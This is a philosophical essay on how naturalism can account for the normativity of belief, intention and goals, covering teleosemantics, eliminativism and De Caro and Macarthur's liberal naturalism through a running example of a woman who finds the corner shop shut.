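# Naturalism and Normativity: Non-Reductive Accounts of Belief, Intention and Goals

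## What has to be explained: beliefs, intentions and goals in a natural world

Naturalism is the view that everything real belongs to nature, and that gods, spirits and immaterial souls do not exist. Something is normative if people can assess it as correct or incorrect, or if it bears on what someone ought to think or do. Naturalism and normativity are hard to combine because physicists, chemists and biologists describe how things are and how they behave, and mistakes and good reasons do not seem to be among the things they describe. Yet people make mistakes and have reasons, because they have beliefs, intentions and goals. Some philosophers reply that a belief is just something that the natural sciences describe. Others think that beliefs are real and part of nature, but that no natural science captures everything about them. Accounts of the second kind are called non-reductive, and Mario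 De Caro and David Macarthur gathered many of them in two collections, *Naturalism in Question* (2004) and *Naturalism and Normativity* (2010).

### One ordinary case

A woman believes that the shop on the corner is open. She intends to buy bread there, walks over, and finds the door locked.

Her belief is about the shop, and her intention is about buying bread. Philosophers call states that are about something *intentional states*. The *content* of such a state is what it represents or aims at. For example, the content of her belief is that the shop is open. The term "intentional" is a little misleading, since intentions are only one kind of intentional state, along with beliefs, desires, hopes and fears.

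Her mental states can also go wrong. Her belief is false, and she doesn't do what she intended. But the lock on the door and her blood sugar level aren't mistaken about anything.

Finally, other people can criticise her states by giving reasons. If a notice about the holiday had hung in the window all week and she had read it, she should have known better. If instead a burst pipe had closed the shop ten minutes before she set out, her belief would have been just as false, but not unreasonable. Intentions are open to criticism too. If she knew that the shop was shut and still set out to buy bread there, her intention was at fault even before she reached the door.

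A regularity with enough exceptions stops being a regularity, but a norm can still apply after a great many breaches. That a shop opens at eight on most days is a regularity. If everyone in the street believed it was open on a holiday when it was closed, they would all be mistaken, even though they agreed. The word "should" blurs the difference because it can express either a prediction or a criticism. "The bread should be ready by now" is a prediction, and if the bread is late, the mistake is in the prediction, not the bread. "You should have read the notice" is a criticism, and it still holds however many people walk past notices without reading them.

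### Belief, desire, intention, goal

Beliefs and desires differ in what has to change when their content does not match the world. The standard illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and is quoted in Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his action, and he can correct it by going back for butter. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, which the detective has to change. This difference is called *direction of fit*. Beliefs should match the world, whereas the world has to change to match desires and intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups suspecting and expecting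 with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

A belief is a state of taking something to be so, and it is correct only if the thing is so. A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. An intention differs from even a strong desire because it involves commitment. The woman may want cake more than bread and still have settled on bread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits Michael Bratman, among others, with stressing this commitment. People often want both to go out and to stay in, but someone who intends to do both is confused. A goal is what a desire or an intention is for, here having bread in the house. People also use "goal" more loosely, for example of a root growing towards water. Philosophers disagree about whether the root has a simpler form of the same thing or whether this is only a manner of speaking.

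We speak of intention in three ways. On Monday a woman intends to buy bread on Tuesday. On Tuesday she walks to the corner with the intention of buying bread, and she walks there intentionally. Most philosophers of action now take intending to be a mental state and explain intentional action in terms of it. Some followers of Anscombe disagree, holding that to intend to buy bread is already to be in the process of buying it, however little progress one has made.

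"Direction of fit" is a useful label, but it is less clear that it explains what a belief is. The rule that beliefs should match the world is a norm, and Michael Smith (1994) tried to say the same thing without one. Very roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the believer has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about that p. Sobel and Copp offer counterexamples to both claims. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles ahead but still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants a team to win, but the desire disappears when the team starts losing. Smith could require that the driver believe what the perception shows, but then he would be using belief to define belief.

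Sobel and Copp also object to putting the "should" back. The claim that a belief is proper only if it is true, whereas a desire can be proper while unsatisfied, takes for granted the difference between truth and satisfaction, which is what had to be explained. Their argument shows how hard it is to keep norms out of even the most basic definitions in this area, though it does not show that every descriptive account must fail, since Smith's is one fairly simple proposal.

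### Descartes and the moving body

One old answer places thinking outside the physical world. In the *Sixth Meditation*, Descartes argued that he could clearly and distinctly understand himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and his body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He held that God could make things exist apart if he could clearly understand them apart, and concluded that he was distinct from his body and could exist without it. He also argued that mind and body must differ because any body can be divided into parts, and he could find no parts in his mind. The view that the mind is an immaterial substance distinct from the body is called *Cartesian dualism*. Descartes still thought that mind and body are closely intermingled, because people feel pain when they are hurt and do not merely observe the damage as a sailor observes damage to his ship.

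In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask Descartes how a soul that only thinks could make a body do anything. Stencil (2023), in *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul*, explains her reasoning. She held that a thing's movement depends on its being pushed, on the manner of the push, or on the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and shape requires extension in space. Descartes had denied that the soul has extension, and Elisabeth could not see how an immaterial thing could touch anything. If Elisabeth was right, the woman's decision to go to the shop could never move her legs. In Stencil's reading, Elisabeth was objecting more fundamentally to Descartes's conception of the soul as a purely thinking thing. She also asked how, if soul and body had nothing in common, vapours could stop a soul from reasoning well.

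Her list of the ways to move a body reflects the mechanics of her day, and a magnet would already be an awkward case for it. But a dualist still has to explain how something with no location or physical properties acts on nerves and muscles, and naturalists of every kind have stopped expecting an explanation. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of De Caro and Macarthur's 2010 collection lists Cartesian minds, along with spirits, among the things that both strict and liberal naturalists reject. The two groups disagree about normativity.

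Rejecting the immaterial mind leaves more to explain than how the brain works. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, whose work influenced much of the non-reductive tradition, saw no barrier in principle to identifying thoughts with brain processes. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, he compared thoughts to moves in chess. Someone who follows a game by telegraph can know the moves without knowing what the pieces are made of, because castling is defined by its role in the game. Thoughts may also be defined by their roles, which processes in neurons carry out. But Sellars added that people also find themselves faced with standards, including ethical and logical ones, which they may or may not meet. Identifying a thought with a brain process does not yet explain what it is for the thought to fall short of a standard.

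Suppose neuroscientists find the pattern of activity that is the woman's belief. They can trace what caused it and how it set her legs in motion, and they can note that the shop was shut. But nothing in their account obviously amounts to the pattern's being *wrong*, or to her having had good reason to doubt her belief. Dualism does little to close this gap, since nothing about being made of soul rather than brain makes a state correct or mistaken.

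### Scientific naturalism and the placement problem

Defenders of *scientific naturalism*, the strict form of naturalism, hold one or both of two theses. According to De Caro and Macarthur's definitions, as reported in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the ontological thesis is that the world contains only what scientific explanations commit us to, and the methodological thesis is that scientific inquiry is the only genuine source of knowledge or understanding. A person can accept one without the other, for instance by granting that only physical things exist but thinking that historians and novelists understand some of them in ways that no scientist does.

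Naturalists also differ over which sciences count. De Caro (2023), in *Between the Placement Problem and the Reconciliation Problem*, contrasts Alex Rosenberg, who holds that reality consists of fermions, bosons and whatever they make up, with John Searle, who treats the natural sciences as a whole as the final authority and doubts that biology reduces to physics.

The Australian philosopher Huw Price put the resulting difficulty as a question, which De Caro quotes. Supposing that nothing exists outside nature, "how are we to 'place' moral facts, mathematical facts, meaning facts, and so on?" This is the *placement problem*. For the woman at the locked door it comes to three claims that cannot all be true:

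- Everything real is something that the natural sciences describe.
- The woman's belief really was mistaken, and she really had a reason to doubt it.
- Being mistaken and having a reason are not things that the natural sciences describe.

Each is plausible on its own, but any two rule out the third. Price himself thinks the question rests on a mistaken picture of what talk about meaning and value is for. Those who deny that the natural sciences describe everything real don't have to find a place for anything in the scientific description, but they do have to explain how the ordinary and scientific descriptions of the world fit together.

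### Two images and the space of reasons

Sellars described the same tension as one between two images of human beings in the world. The *manifest image* is the framework in which people first came to think of themselves as people. It contains persons who deliberate and act, and tables that are brown all the way across. It has room for careful observation and statistics, and is neither naive nor out of date. But Sellars stipulated that it excludes postulating imperceptible things to explain how perceptible things behave. The *scientific image* comes from postulating such things, and it contains particles, fields and nerve cells. Each image appears complete, and Sellars compared the philosopher's task to stereoscopic vision, in which two views of one landscape fuse.

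He did not give the two equal standing in every respect. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars wrote that when it comes to describing and explaining the world, "science is the measure of all things". But the same essay contains the distinction that non-reductive philosophers have relied on ever since. Sellars argued that reliably saying "This is green" when something green is in view is not enough for knowledge. The speaker must also know that such remarks are trustworthy signs of green things in standard conditions, and so be able to justify them. He concluded that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describing it empirically.

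To place a state in the *space of reasons* is to consider what justifies it rather than what causes it. The holiday notice belongs there as a reason to doubt that the shop is open, while the light that travelled from the notice to the woman's eye is part of the causal story. Sellars's remark was about knowing, and later philosophers extended it to believing and intending.

He went further about persons, holding that no one could rebuild the concept of a person, as someone with rights and duties, out of the concepts of the scientific image. He connected this with the irreducibility of "ought" to "is". His remedy was to add the language of shared intentions, of what *we* shall do, to the scientific image. This language is not another way of describing things. He called the impossibility strictly logical but said that he would not argue the point there.

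### Reduction and supervenience

To *reduce* facts of one kind to facts of another is to show, by identity, definition or law, that the first are nothing over and above the second. In Sellars's example, doctors could speak of germs as whatever multiplies unseen in the body and spreads disease, and microscopists could then identify germs with bacilli, leaving no separate germ facts to account for. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (Butterfield 2011) gives the logical version, in which one uses suitable definitions to deduce the claims being reduced. In the woman's case, that would require defining, in terms a natural scientist could accept, what it is to believe that the shop is open and to be mistaken about it.

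*Supervenience* is a weaker relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) says that one set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first set without differing in the second. If a forger copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule, the copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, so that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas. The painting's price at auction does not supervene on those properties, because it depends on who painted it.

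The correctness of a belief is like the price in this respect. An exact duplicate of the woman, in a town where the shop is open, has the same brain but a true belief. So the supervenience base has to include her surroundings as well as her brain. De Caro works with *global* supervenience, on which two worlds that are physically identical throughout are also mentally identical.

Reduction entails supervenience, but not the reverse. De Caro's example of the belief that 5 + 7 = 12 shows one reason why. Many different physical configurations can underlie that belief, and there can always be another that nobody has listed. The belief may still supervene on the physical world, but no one can write down the physical definition that a reduction requires. Butterfield describes supervenience as what reduction becomes if definitions can be infinitely long.

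Supervenience is not enough for reduction. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, gives the example that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today, because arithmetic cannot vary at all and so cannot vary without a change in what she wears. Yet nobody would reduce arithmetic to facts about Sara's clothes. Even a Cartesian dualist, who believes in immaterial souls, can accept that the mental supervenes on the physical, provided that laws of nature tie the states of souls to the states of bodies.

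Dualists, however, can accept only a link that holds by natural law, not one that holds with absolute necessity. Some philosophers think that if the physical facts fix the mental facts in that stronger way, the mental facts are nothing extra, while others dispute the inference. Either way, supervenience is a pattern that needs explaining. Bennett quotes Simon Blackburn on this: "What is interesting is the reason why it holds." A philosopher who accepts the pattern but rejects reduction has to explain it some other way.

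### The main positions

- Reductive naturalists hold that the woman's belief, and its being mistaken, are facts that the natural sciences can describe, perhaps as facts about the biological function of such states.
- Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs or intentions, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.
- Liberal naturalists, as De Caro and Macarthur use the name, hold that some real things and some ways of understanding are irreducible to science, compatible with it and not supernatural.
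- John McDowell, Akeel Bilgrami and T. M. Scanlon hold, in different ways, that reasons or values are there for people to respond to and are not projections of the human mind.
- Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour makes best sense when someone ascribes them.
- Price and Robert Brandom explain talk of meaning, belief and reasons by what speakers do with it, and not by what it represents.

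## The position to be answered: reducing or eliminating beliefs and goals

Scientific naturalists start from the success of science. Alex Rosenberg trusts physics because of its record of explanation, prediction and technology. In a passage De Caro quotes, he writes that this record would be a "totally inexplicable mystery or coincidence" if physics were wrong about the world. Naturalists also stress that the physical world is unified. The woman on her way to buy bread is made of the same kinds of particles as the pavement. Rosenberg holds that the facts about particles fix all the other facts. If he is right, they also fix what she believes, and it is reasonable to ask how.

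The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real. He expected that when physicists finish their list of the basic properties of things, it will include spin and charge but not *aboutness*, the property of being about something. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, quotes his conclusion: "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Boghossian objects that Fodor gives no reason why a property must be identical with physical properties, or supervene on them, to be real. But he agrees that anyone who accepts supervenience needs the kind of theory Fodor wanted. If some arrangement of molecules guarantees that a person believes Lully was a better composer than Purcell, there ought to be an explanation of how.

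That explanation can't rely on meaning. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that an English sentence means what it does because speakers understand it in a certain way. But their understanding is itself a mental state with content. If every such state got its content from being understood in a further mental state, the explanation would never end. So some states must have content in their own right. Philosophers call this *original intentionality*, and reductionists try to explain what gives it to those states.

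### The frog

Frogs catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things, so a healthy frog will also snap at a passing speck of dirt. Some state in its brain connects the sight to the snap, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that state means. The frog is mistaken about the dirt if the state means that there is a fly, or that there is food, but not if it means only that there is a small, dark, moving thing.

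### Information

Fred Dretske built his account on information, which he thought exists in the world whether or not anyone interprets it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals that made them. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the idea using probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when both of these hold:

- P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1
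- P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the reading makes it certain that there is some, and it wasn't certain already. (Dretske sets aside remote possibilities, such as the gauge's spring suddenly behaving like putty.)

One of his reasons for requiring a probability of 1 was that information should survive copying. Suppose 0.9 were enough. B might have a probability of 0.91 given C, and A a probability of 0.91 given B, while A's probability given C was below 0.9. C would then not carry the information about A, even though each step met the threshold.

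There is therefore no false information. If the needle sticks at half when the tank is empty, the reading carries no information about the petrol. Beliefs can be false, so Dretske needed more than information to explain them. He compared inner states to the symbols on a map. Blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and it still means water where a careless mapmaker has put it on dry land. He thought learning takes the place of the mapmakers' convention in the brain. A child who sees enough birds, and gets some correction, develops an inner state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same kind of state occurs without that information, and the child has a false belief.

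But if an aeroplane had flown over during the lessons, the child would probably have called it a bird too, so it is unclear why the state means *bird* and not *bird or aeroplane*. A teacher would have corrected the child, but only because of what the teacher thinks a bird is, and that thought also needs explaining. Boghossian illustrates this general difficulty, known as the *disjunction problem*, with a cow that looks like a horse. If a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it, and such cows cause the symbol for horses, then the symbol means *horse or cow*, and applying it to a cow is not a mistake.

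The frog is in the same position. Both flies and dirt produce its state, so the state does not make it certain that a fly is there, or even that food is. At most, the state carries the information that something small, dark and moving is there, in which case the frog is right about the dirt. Appealing to learning does not help either if frogs hatch with this detector.

Dretske later turned to biological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes his example of ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up instead, which kills them. That looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. In 1986 Dretske proposed that only creatures able to learn new ways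 of detecting the same thing have states with determinate content. This seemed to rule out error in innate perception, and he appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

### Biological function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. The noise made no difference to selection. *Teleosemantics* is the view that content depends on functions in this sense.

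In Ruth Millikan's version, a representation is a message between a producer and a consumer that evolved, or learned, to work together. A beaver that sees danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that fires the tongue is the consumer. The consumer's function is to get food. Millikan takes the signal's content to be what the signal had to correspond to when ancestral frogs succeeded in this, which was food. The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time, and a frog that snaps at dirt is mistaken.

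Fodor objected with an imagined pond in which all the flies are small, dark, moving things and all the small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies is then as useful to a frog as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we can describe its detector's function either way. If the detector's content depends on which description we choose, describing its function doesn't reduce that content to biology.

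Defenders of teleosemantics have replied in different ways:

- Karen Neander argued that natural selection can favour a visual system only for responding to what affects it. Whether an object is nutritious makes no difference to a frog's eye, so the state means *small, dark, moving thing*. The frog is right about the dirt, but a frog with brain damage that snaps at an experimenter's hand is wrong.
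- Papineau thinks the state means *flying insect*. Each part of a body has a most immediate function. The heart's is to pump, and it isn't the heart's fault if the lungs fail to supply oxygen. Similarly, the function peculiar to the tongue mechanism is to catch insects, whatever happens in the stomach afterwards.
- Nicholas Agar includes everything that mattered to selection, so that the state means *small, dark, moving frog food*.
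- Karl Bergman accepts that there is no single right answer. He compares this to ordinary vagueness and argues that it does not spread to human beliefs.

Most functional theories, then, give a definite answer about the content, but their answers differ even though everyone agrees about the frogs. Neander defends hers partly because it suits vision scientists' explanations. Carolyn Price, whose theory resembles Millikan's, defends a similar choice in another case because it makes better sense of what the animals do. If the right answer depends on what we want to explain, a milder form of Fodor's worry remains.

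These theories also make content depend on ancestry. In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, would greet Davidson's friends and seem to talk philosophy. But he has no evolutionary history, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that none of his states has a function and that he believes nothing.

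Many people find this hard to accept. Papineau answers that teleosemantics is a discovery about actual creatures and not an analysis of the everyday concept of representation, just as discovering that water is H2O was not analysing the word "water". All actual creatures that represent things have histories of selection. He admits that if a swampman really turned up, teleosemantics would be false.

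### Causal role

One could instead define mental states by what they do now, without reference to their history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes David Lewis's method, which starts from the platitudes of everyday psychology. For example, someone who wants bread and believes that going to the corner is the best way to get it will tend to go to the corner. Lewis treated "belief" and "desire" as names for whatever states come close enough to playing the roles that such platitudes describe. This approach is called *functionalism*, though "function" here means a state's causal role, not what it was selected to do.

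That tells us what makes a state a belief, but we still need to know what makes it a belief that the shop is open. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that a belief is true exactly when acting on it would satisfy the person's desires. The woman's walk will get her bread if the shop is open, so on this account she believes that it is open. But the walk also depends on her beliefs about where the shop is and whether she has money. One can try to isolate each belief by comparing the different sets of beliefs it belongs to. Even then, her success depends on conditions she may have no beliefs about, such as normal gravity.

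The frog's state has hardly any role that could help settle what it means. Papineau reports that frogs seem to have no central system in which belief-like states serve desire-like ones. Separate channels guide catching prey, avoiding obstacles and fleeing threats, and damage can affect one without the others. So we can't ask which result would satisfy the frog's desire. If the frog's end is to keep its body in balance, the state means *food*. If its end is to catch insects, the state means *fly*. If we can go only by what triggers the snap, the state means *dot*.

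Error is also hard to explain. The state's actual causal role includes making the frog snap at dirt, and to call that a mistake we have to decide which part of the role is the correct part. Saul Kripke raised this difficulty in his work on following rules. None of the three accounts requires a brain made of neurons, and in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Goldstein and Levinstein apply versions of all three to language models.

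### Malfunction and mistake

Biological functions share an important feature with norms, since they still apply however often they go unfulfilled. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, as Papineau notes, but fertilising an egg is still their function. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why a doctor can call it defective. If truth is a matter of function, a belief can be false in much the same way, with nothing supernatural involved.

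It is less clear that reasons involve this kind of norm. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories suggests that defenders of these theories may all agree that no "ought" follows from a statement about function alone. They take both functional norms and the norms of content to be descriptive. The woman's belief about the shop is false, but that doesn't settle whether she ought to have known better.

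Critics think that separate question is the important one. Her belief was false in both versions of the story, the holiday notice and the burst pipe, but unreasonable only in the first. A teleosemanticist can distinguish the two cases, perhaps by saying that the system that forms her beliefs has the function of responding to evidence and failed to do so only in the case of the notice. But doctors draw the same distinction between a diseased heart and a healthy one starved of oxygen, and nobody considers the diseased heart unreasonable.

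Papineau discusses a harder, hypothetical case in which most people overestimate their social standing, and natural selection favoured this because it keeps them enterprising. Such beliefs would be useful because they were false. He answers that they have two functions, guiding action and raising self-esteem, and that only guiding action determines their content. That seems a fair defence of his theory of content. But someone with good evidence of her low standing has a reason to believe it, whatever natural selection favoured, and it is hard to see how a history of selection could determine which function she should go by. Teleosemanticists can reply that they set out to explain truth and falsity, not reasons, but that reply is enough only if having a belief doesn't itself involve being answerable to reasons.

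### Eliminativism

Eliminativists agree that beliefs do not reduce to anything in the brain, and conclude that beliefs do not exist. The best-known are Paul and Patricia Churchland. They start from the idea, shared with Sellars, that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory for explaining behaviour. Philosophers call this theory *folk psychology*, and like any theory it could be wrong.

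When a new theory replaces an old one, people may keep believing in the things the old theory described or conclude that they never existed. When physicists discovered that light is electromagnetic radiation, they revised many opinions about light, but no one concluded that light did not exist. When doctors stopped explaining strange behaviour by demons, nothing in the new explanations resembled a demon, and people stopped believing in them. The Churchlands expect the same to happen to beliefs. In a 1981 article Paul Churchland complained that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness, and that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks.

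Rosenberg's case for elimination starts from physics. In a passage De Caro quotes, Rosenberg says that science forces a very disillusioned "take" on reality and answers "No" to most of our hopeful questions about purpose, morality and the character of thought. He and Fodor both think that aboutness is not among the basic features of the world. Fodor inferred that it must be something else, but someone who doubts that it can be identified with anything else may infer that it isn't real.

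On a milder view, beliefs are like weeds. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category, and psychologists may likewise find no use for "belief". That would create difficulties for psychologists, but it would give the woman no reason to doubt that she had a belief about the shop.

### Does eliminativism defeat itself?

It is tempting to reply that nobody could believe eliminativism if it were true. Baker (1988), in *Saving Belief*, argued that concepts such as belief are irreducible but indispensable, and need no foundation in physicalism. It was Lynne Rudder Baker who described giving them up as "cognitive suicide". Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, sets out a naive version of the charge, which goes roughly like this:

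1. An eliminativist says, and means it, that beliefs do not exist.
2. She must therefore believe what she says.
3. That makes at least one belief.
4. Her position is therefore incoherent.

Devitt is not an eliminativist, but he thinks the argument is hopeless because step 2 assumes what the eliminativist denies. The eliminativist will describe her own state in whatever terms replace "belief" in the new theory.

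Boghossian's version is more careful. He asks what an eliminativist about content should say about sentences like "She believes that the shop is open." One option is to call them all false. But, roughly, a sentence can be false only if there are conditions under which it would be true, and a sentence with such conditions has content, which the eliminativist says nothing has. Devitt replies, much as before, that an eliminativist who rejects content will also reject this notion of falsity and will find some other fault with the sentences, for example that the evidence disconfirms them.

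Devitt seems right that neither argument shows a contradiction, but he doesn't think this makes eliminativism plausible. Its defenders need a very strong argument against folk psychology and another way to describe, explain and predict what people do and say, and he thought none had come close to providing either. Tümkaya, who defends the Churchlands, admits the theory still needs a lot of work but sees no obstacle they could not overcome.

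Even if they succeeded, the problem of normativity would remain. Devitt says that the replacement for "false" would pick out sentences that are open to criticism for not meeting our standards. An eliminativist who tells us to give up folk psychology because the evidence is against it is giving us a reason. She may be able to do this without mentioning beliefs, but she still has to explain what makes something a good reason.

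### Do failed reductions show that reduction is impossible?

De Caro thinks that no proposed reduction of mind or value has had much success, and that this is no coincidence. He argues that scientists do not especially look for reductions and have rarely achieved them, though reductionists take the search for them to be one of the most important parts of scientific method. Drawing on Steven Horst, he lists failures to reduce thermodynamics, chemistry and classical mechanics to quantum mechanics, and classical genetics to molecular biology. He also cites doubts about a textbook success, the reduction of the laws of heat to the statistics of moving molecules.

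The comparison with acids is a good answer to anyone who says that beliefs must reduce to physics or not exist. That standard would put the existence of acids in doubt too, and no one proposes to eliminate acids. But the comparison does much less to show that beliefs lie outside the natural sciences, because chemistry is a natural science whether or not it reduces to physics. If beliefs are like acids, a naturalist such as Searle, who doesn't insist on reduction to physics, can accept beliefs too.

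The examples also depend on what counts as a reduction. If reduction means deducing one whole theory from another, there may be very few cases. Papineau wants something more like the discovery that water is H2O, and a list of failed deductions doesn't show that this is impossible.

The repeated failure to reduce belief has several possible explanations. There may be no reduction to find, or there may be one that nobody has found yet, since the theories of Dretske and Millikan date only from the 1980s. Or human beings may not be clever enough to find it, just as no dog will ever prove Pythagoras's theorem. Colin McGinn and other "mysterians" have suggested this about such problems. De Caro finds this last view dogmatic, because it treats problems that we can't solve today as permanently unsolvable. The same caution applies to inferring from forty or fifty years of failure that reduction is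 impossible.

Besides relying on the record, De Caro accepts arguments, from Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon among others, that normative properties are in principle irreducible to non-normative ones. If those arguments work, no future theory of the brain will reduce the fact that the woman had good reason to doubt that the shop was open. The arguments apply to her belief itself only if being a belief is partly a normative matter. Teleosemanticists hold that it is normative at most in the sense in which a heart can be defective.

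## Liberal naturalism as De Caro and Macarthur define it

Liberal naturalists, as Mario De Caro and David Macarthur use the term, deny that the natural sciences can describe everything that exists, but they do not appeal to souls or spirits. Reductionists and eliminativists disagree about whether beliefs exist, but both assume that the natural sciences can describe everything that does. De Caro, of Roma Tre University, and Macarthur, of the University of Sydney, have spent some twenty years collecting the work of philosophers who reject that assumption.

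Their first collection, *Naturalism in Question* (2004), was largely an attack on scientific naturalism. Its contributors include Barry Stroud, Hilary Putnam, John McDowell, Donald Davidson, Jennifer Hornsby and Stanley Cavell. *Naturalism and Normativity* (2010) has sixteen chapters and a more definite aim. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the editors expect the debate over the best form of naturalism to depend largely on which form best accounts for reasons and values, a test that scientific naturalists could also accept. The 37 chapters of *The Routledge Handbook of Liberal Naturalism* (2022) discuss philosophers as early as Aristotle and Spinoza, and apply the view to art, psychoanalysis and John Rawls's political philosophy.

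No chapter title in the 2010 or 2022 book mentions artificial intelligence. The 2004 book has parts on mind, agency, and ethical and aesthetic normativity, but none on machines. A contributor may mention computers in passing, but readers have to work out what liberal naturalism implies about AI mostly from claims about people.

### What makes a naturalism liberal

In the 2010 introduction, rejecting scientific naturalism is a necessary condition for being a liberal naturalist. Scientific naturalism combines an ontological doctrine about what exists with a methodological doctrine about how anyone can know it. A liberal naturalist therefore "rejects the ontological doctrine or the methodological doctrine, or both".

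Because of the "or", people with quite different views count as liberal naturalists. Someone can easily reject only the methodological doctrine, for example by thinking that historians understand purely physical beings in ways that no scientist does. Rejecting only the ontological doctrine is harder. Someone who thought that reasons exist beyond the reach of the sciences, and also that only scientific inquiry gives knowledge, would have to admit that she could not know about the reasons she believed in.

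The condition is not sufficient, because Descartes's view would meet it. The editors therefore also exclude supernatural things, such as spirits and Cartesian minds, and supernatural ways of knowing, such as mystical insight. That leaves room for things that are neither scientific nor supernatural. Macarthur's example is a work of art. A chemist can analyse the pigments in a painting, but we can say that paintings exist without a scientific theory that postulates them.

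### De Caro's three theses

In 2023 De Caro defined liberal naturalism by what its supporters accept, in three theses.

One claim of liberal naturalism is that some real entities are compatible with those in a science-based ontology but can't be reduced to them. For example, a physicist's description of the holiday notice is compatible with the notice having given the woman a reason to doubt that the shop was open, but on De Caro's view the description leaves that reason out. De Caro's earlier article *Two Forms of Non-Reductive Naturalism* makes the stronger claim that such entities are also "ontologically independent" of what the natural sciences explain. That is hard to reconcile with his later statement that the higher levels of reality can't exist without the lower ones. The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough for his purposes.

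He also holds that some legitimate forms of understanding, such as a priori reasoning, conceptual analysis and introspection, are neither reducible to scientific understanding nor incompatible with it. We can see that a false belief can be reasonable by comparing the holiday notice with the burst pipe, without an experiment. The woman knows by introspection that she intends to buy bread, and does not have to watch herself walking to the shop to find out. Introspection is a more awkward example, because psychologists can check what people report about their own minds and sometimes find it wrong. But it does not follow that scientists can replace introspection as a source of knowledge.

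De Caro's remaining thesis is that on some issues philosophy is not continuous with science in content, method or purpose, though it should not conflict with science. Examples in his earlier article include the conditions of a just war and the link between free will and moral responsibility. The same article shows how science limits what a philosopher can say. We can criticise a defence of racism on moral grounds, but scientific evidence that human races do not exist refutes it.

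Huw Price thinks that philosophers should defer to scientists wherever their concerns coincide. De Caro disagrees, and points out that philosophical assumptions have often guided scientists. Galileo accepted the Copernican system because he assumed that the world is geometrically as simple as possible. For the same reason, he rejected Kepler's discovery that the planets move in ellipses. The example shows philosophy influencing science, but it gives De Caro only limited support, since astronomers did not need a better philosophical argument to find out that Galileo was wrong about the ellipses.

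All three theses depend on what "compatible" means. If it meant only "logically consistent", the theses would exclude very little. De Caro accepts that Cartesian souls and divine creation contradict no scientific law. He therefore adds that we should not postulate new things in areas that scientists already explain well. This rule excludes intelligent design, the theory that a higher intelligence guides evolution, because natural selection and genetics already explain how species evolve. It is less clear that the rule excludes the soul, because liberal naturalists themselves think the natural sciences do not fully account for thought. They could reply that a soul would not account for it either, as Elisabeth's questions to Descartes suggest.

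### How the two descriptions fit together

Liberal naturalists avoid the placement problem, but they must still explain how the ordinary and scientific descriptions fit together if neither has priority. De Caro calls this the *reconciliation problem* and distinguishes three answers.

P. F. Strawson, Akeel Bilgrami and Macarthur treat the two descriptions as different in kind. They think we can see the woman as a person with reasons or as an organism with a nervous system, without needing a theory that connects the two. This avoids the problem, but De Caro worries that persons and organisms will then seem to belong to parallel dimensions, even though the woman who misjudged the opening hours is the same woman whose legs carried her to the door.

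John Dupré appeals to *emergence*, the idea that complex things have properties that depend on physical and chemical conditions but that nobody could predict or explain from the properties of their parts. Critics complain that this names the mystery without explaining it, and some emergentists reply that emergence is a brute fact. Tim Crane has argued that we should not decide in advance which facts of nature need further explanation. That is reasonable, but it gives us no reason to think that belief needs no further explanation.

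De Caro seems to prefer global supervenience, so he has to answer Blackburn's question of why such a relation holds. Drawing on the philosopher David Kovacs, he replies that supervenience explains nothing in a strict sense of "explanatory", but neither does causation, and that in a looser sense there is no reason to deny that supervenience explains. I doubt this would satisfy Blackburn, since a doctor who says only that a fever supervenes on the state of the patient's body is right but hasn't identified the cause.

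Some liberal naturalists think that accepting even supervenience would concede too much to their opponents. McDowell considers it harmless. He says that if one action is despicable, then another that is like it in every non-evaluative respect must be despicable too. He adds that G. E. Moore, who thought goodness was not a natural property at all, could say the same. But if Moore could accept supervenience, accepting it does not make anyone a naturalist.

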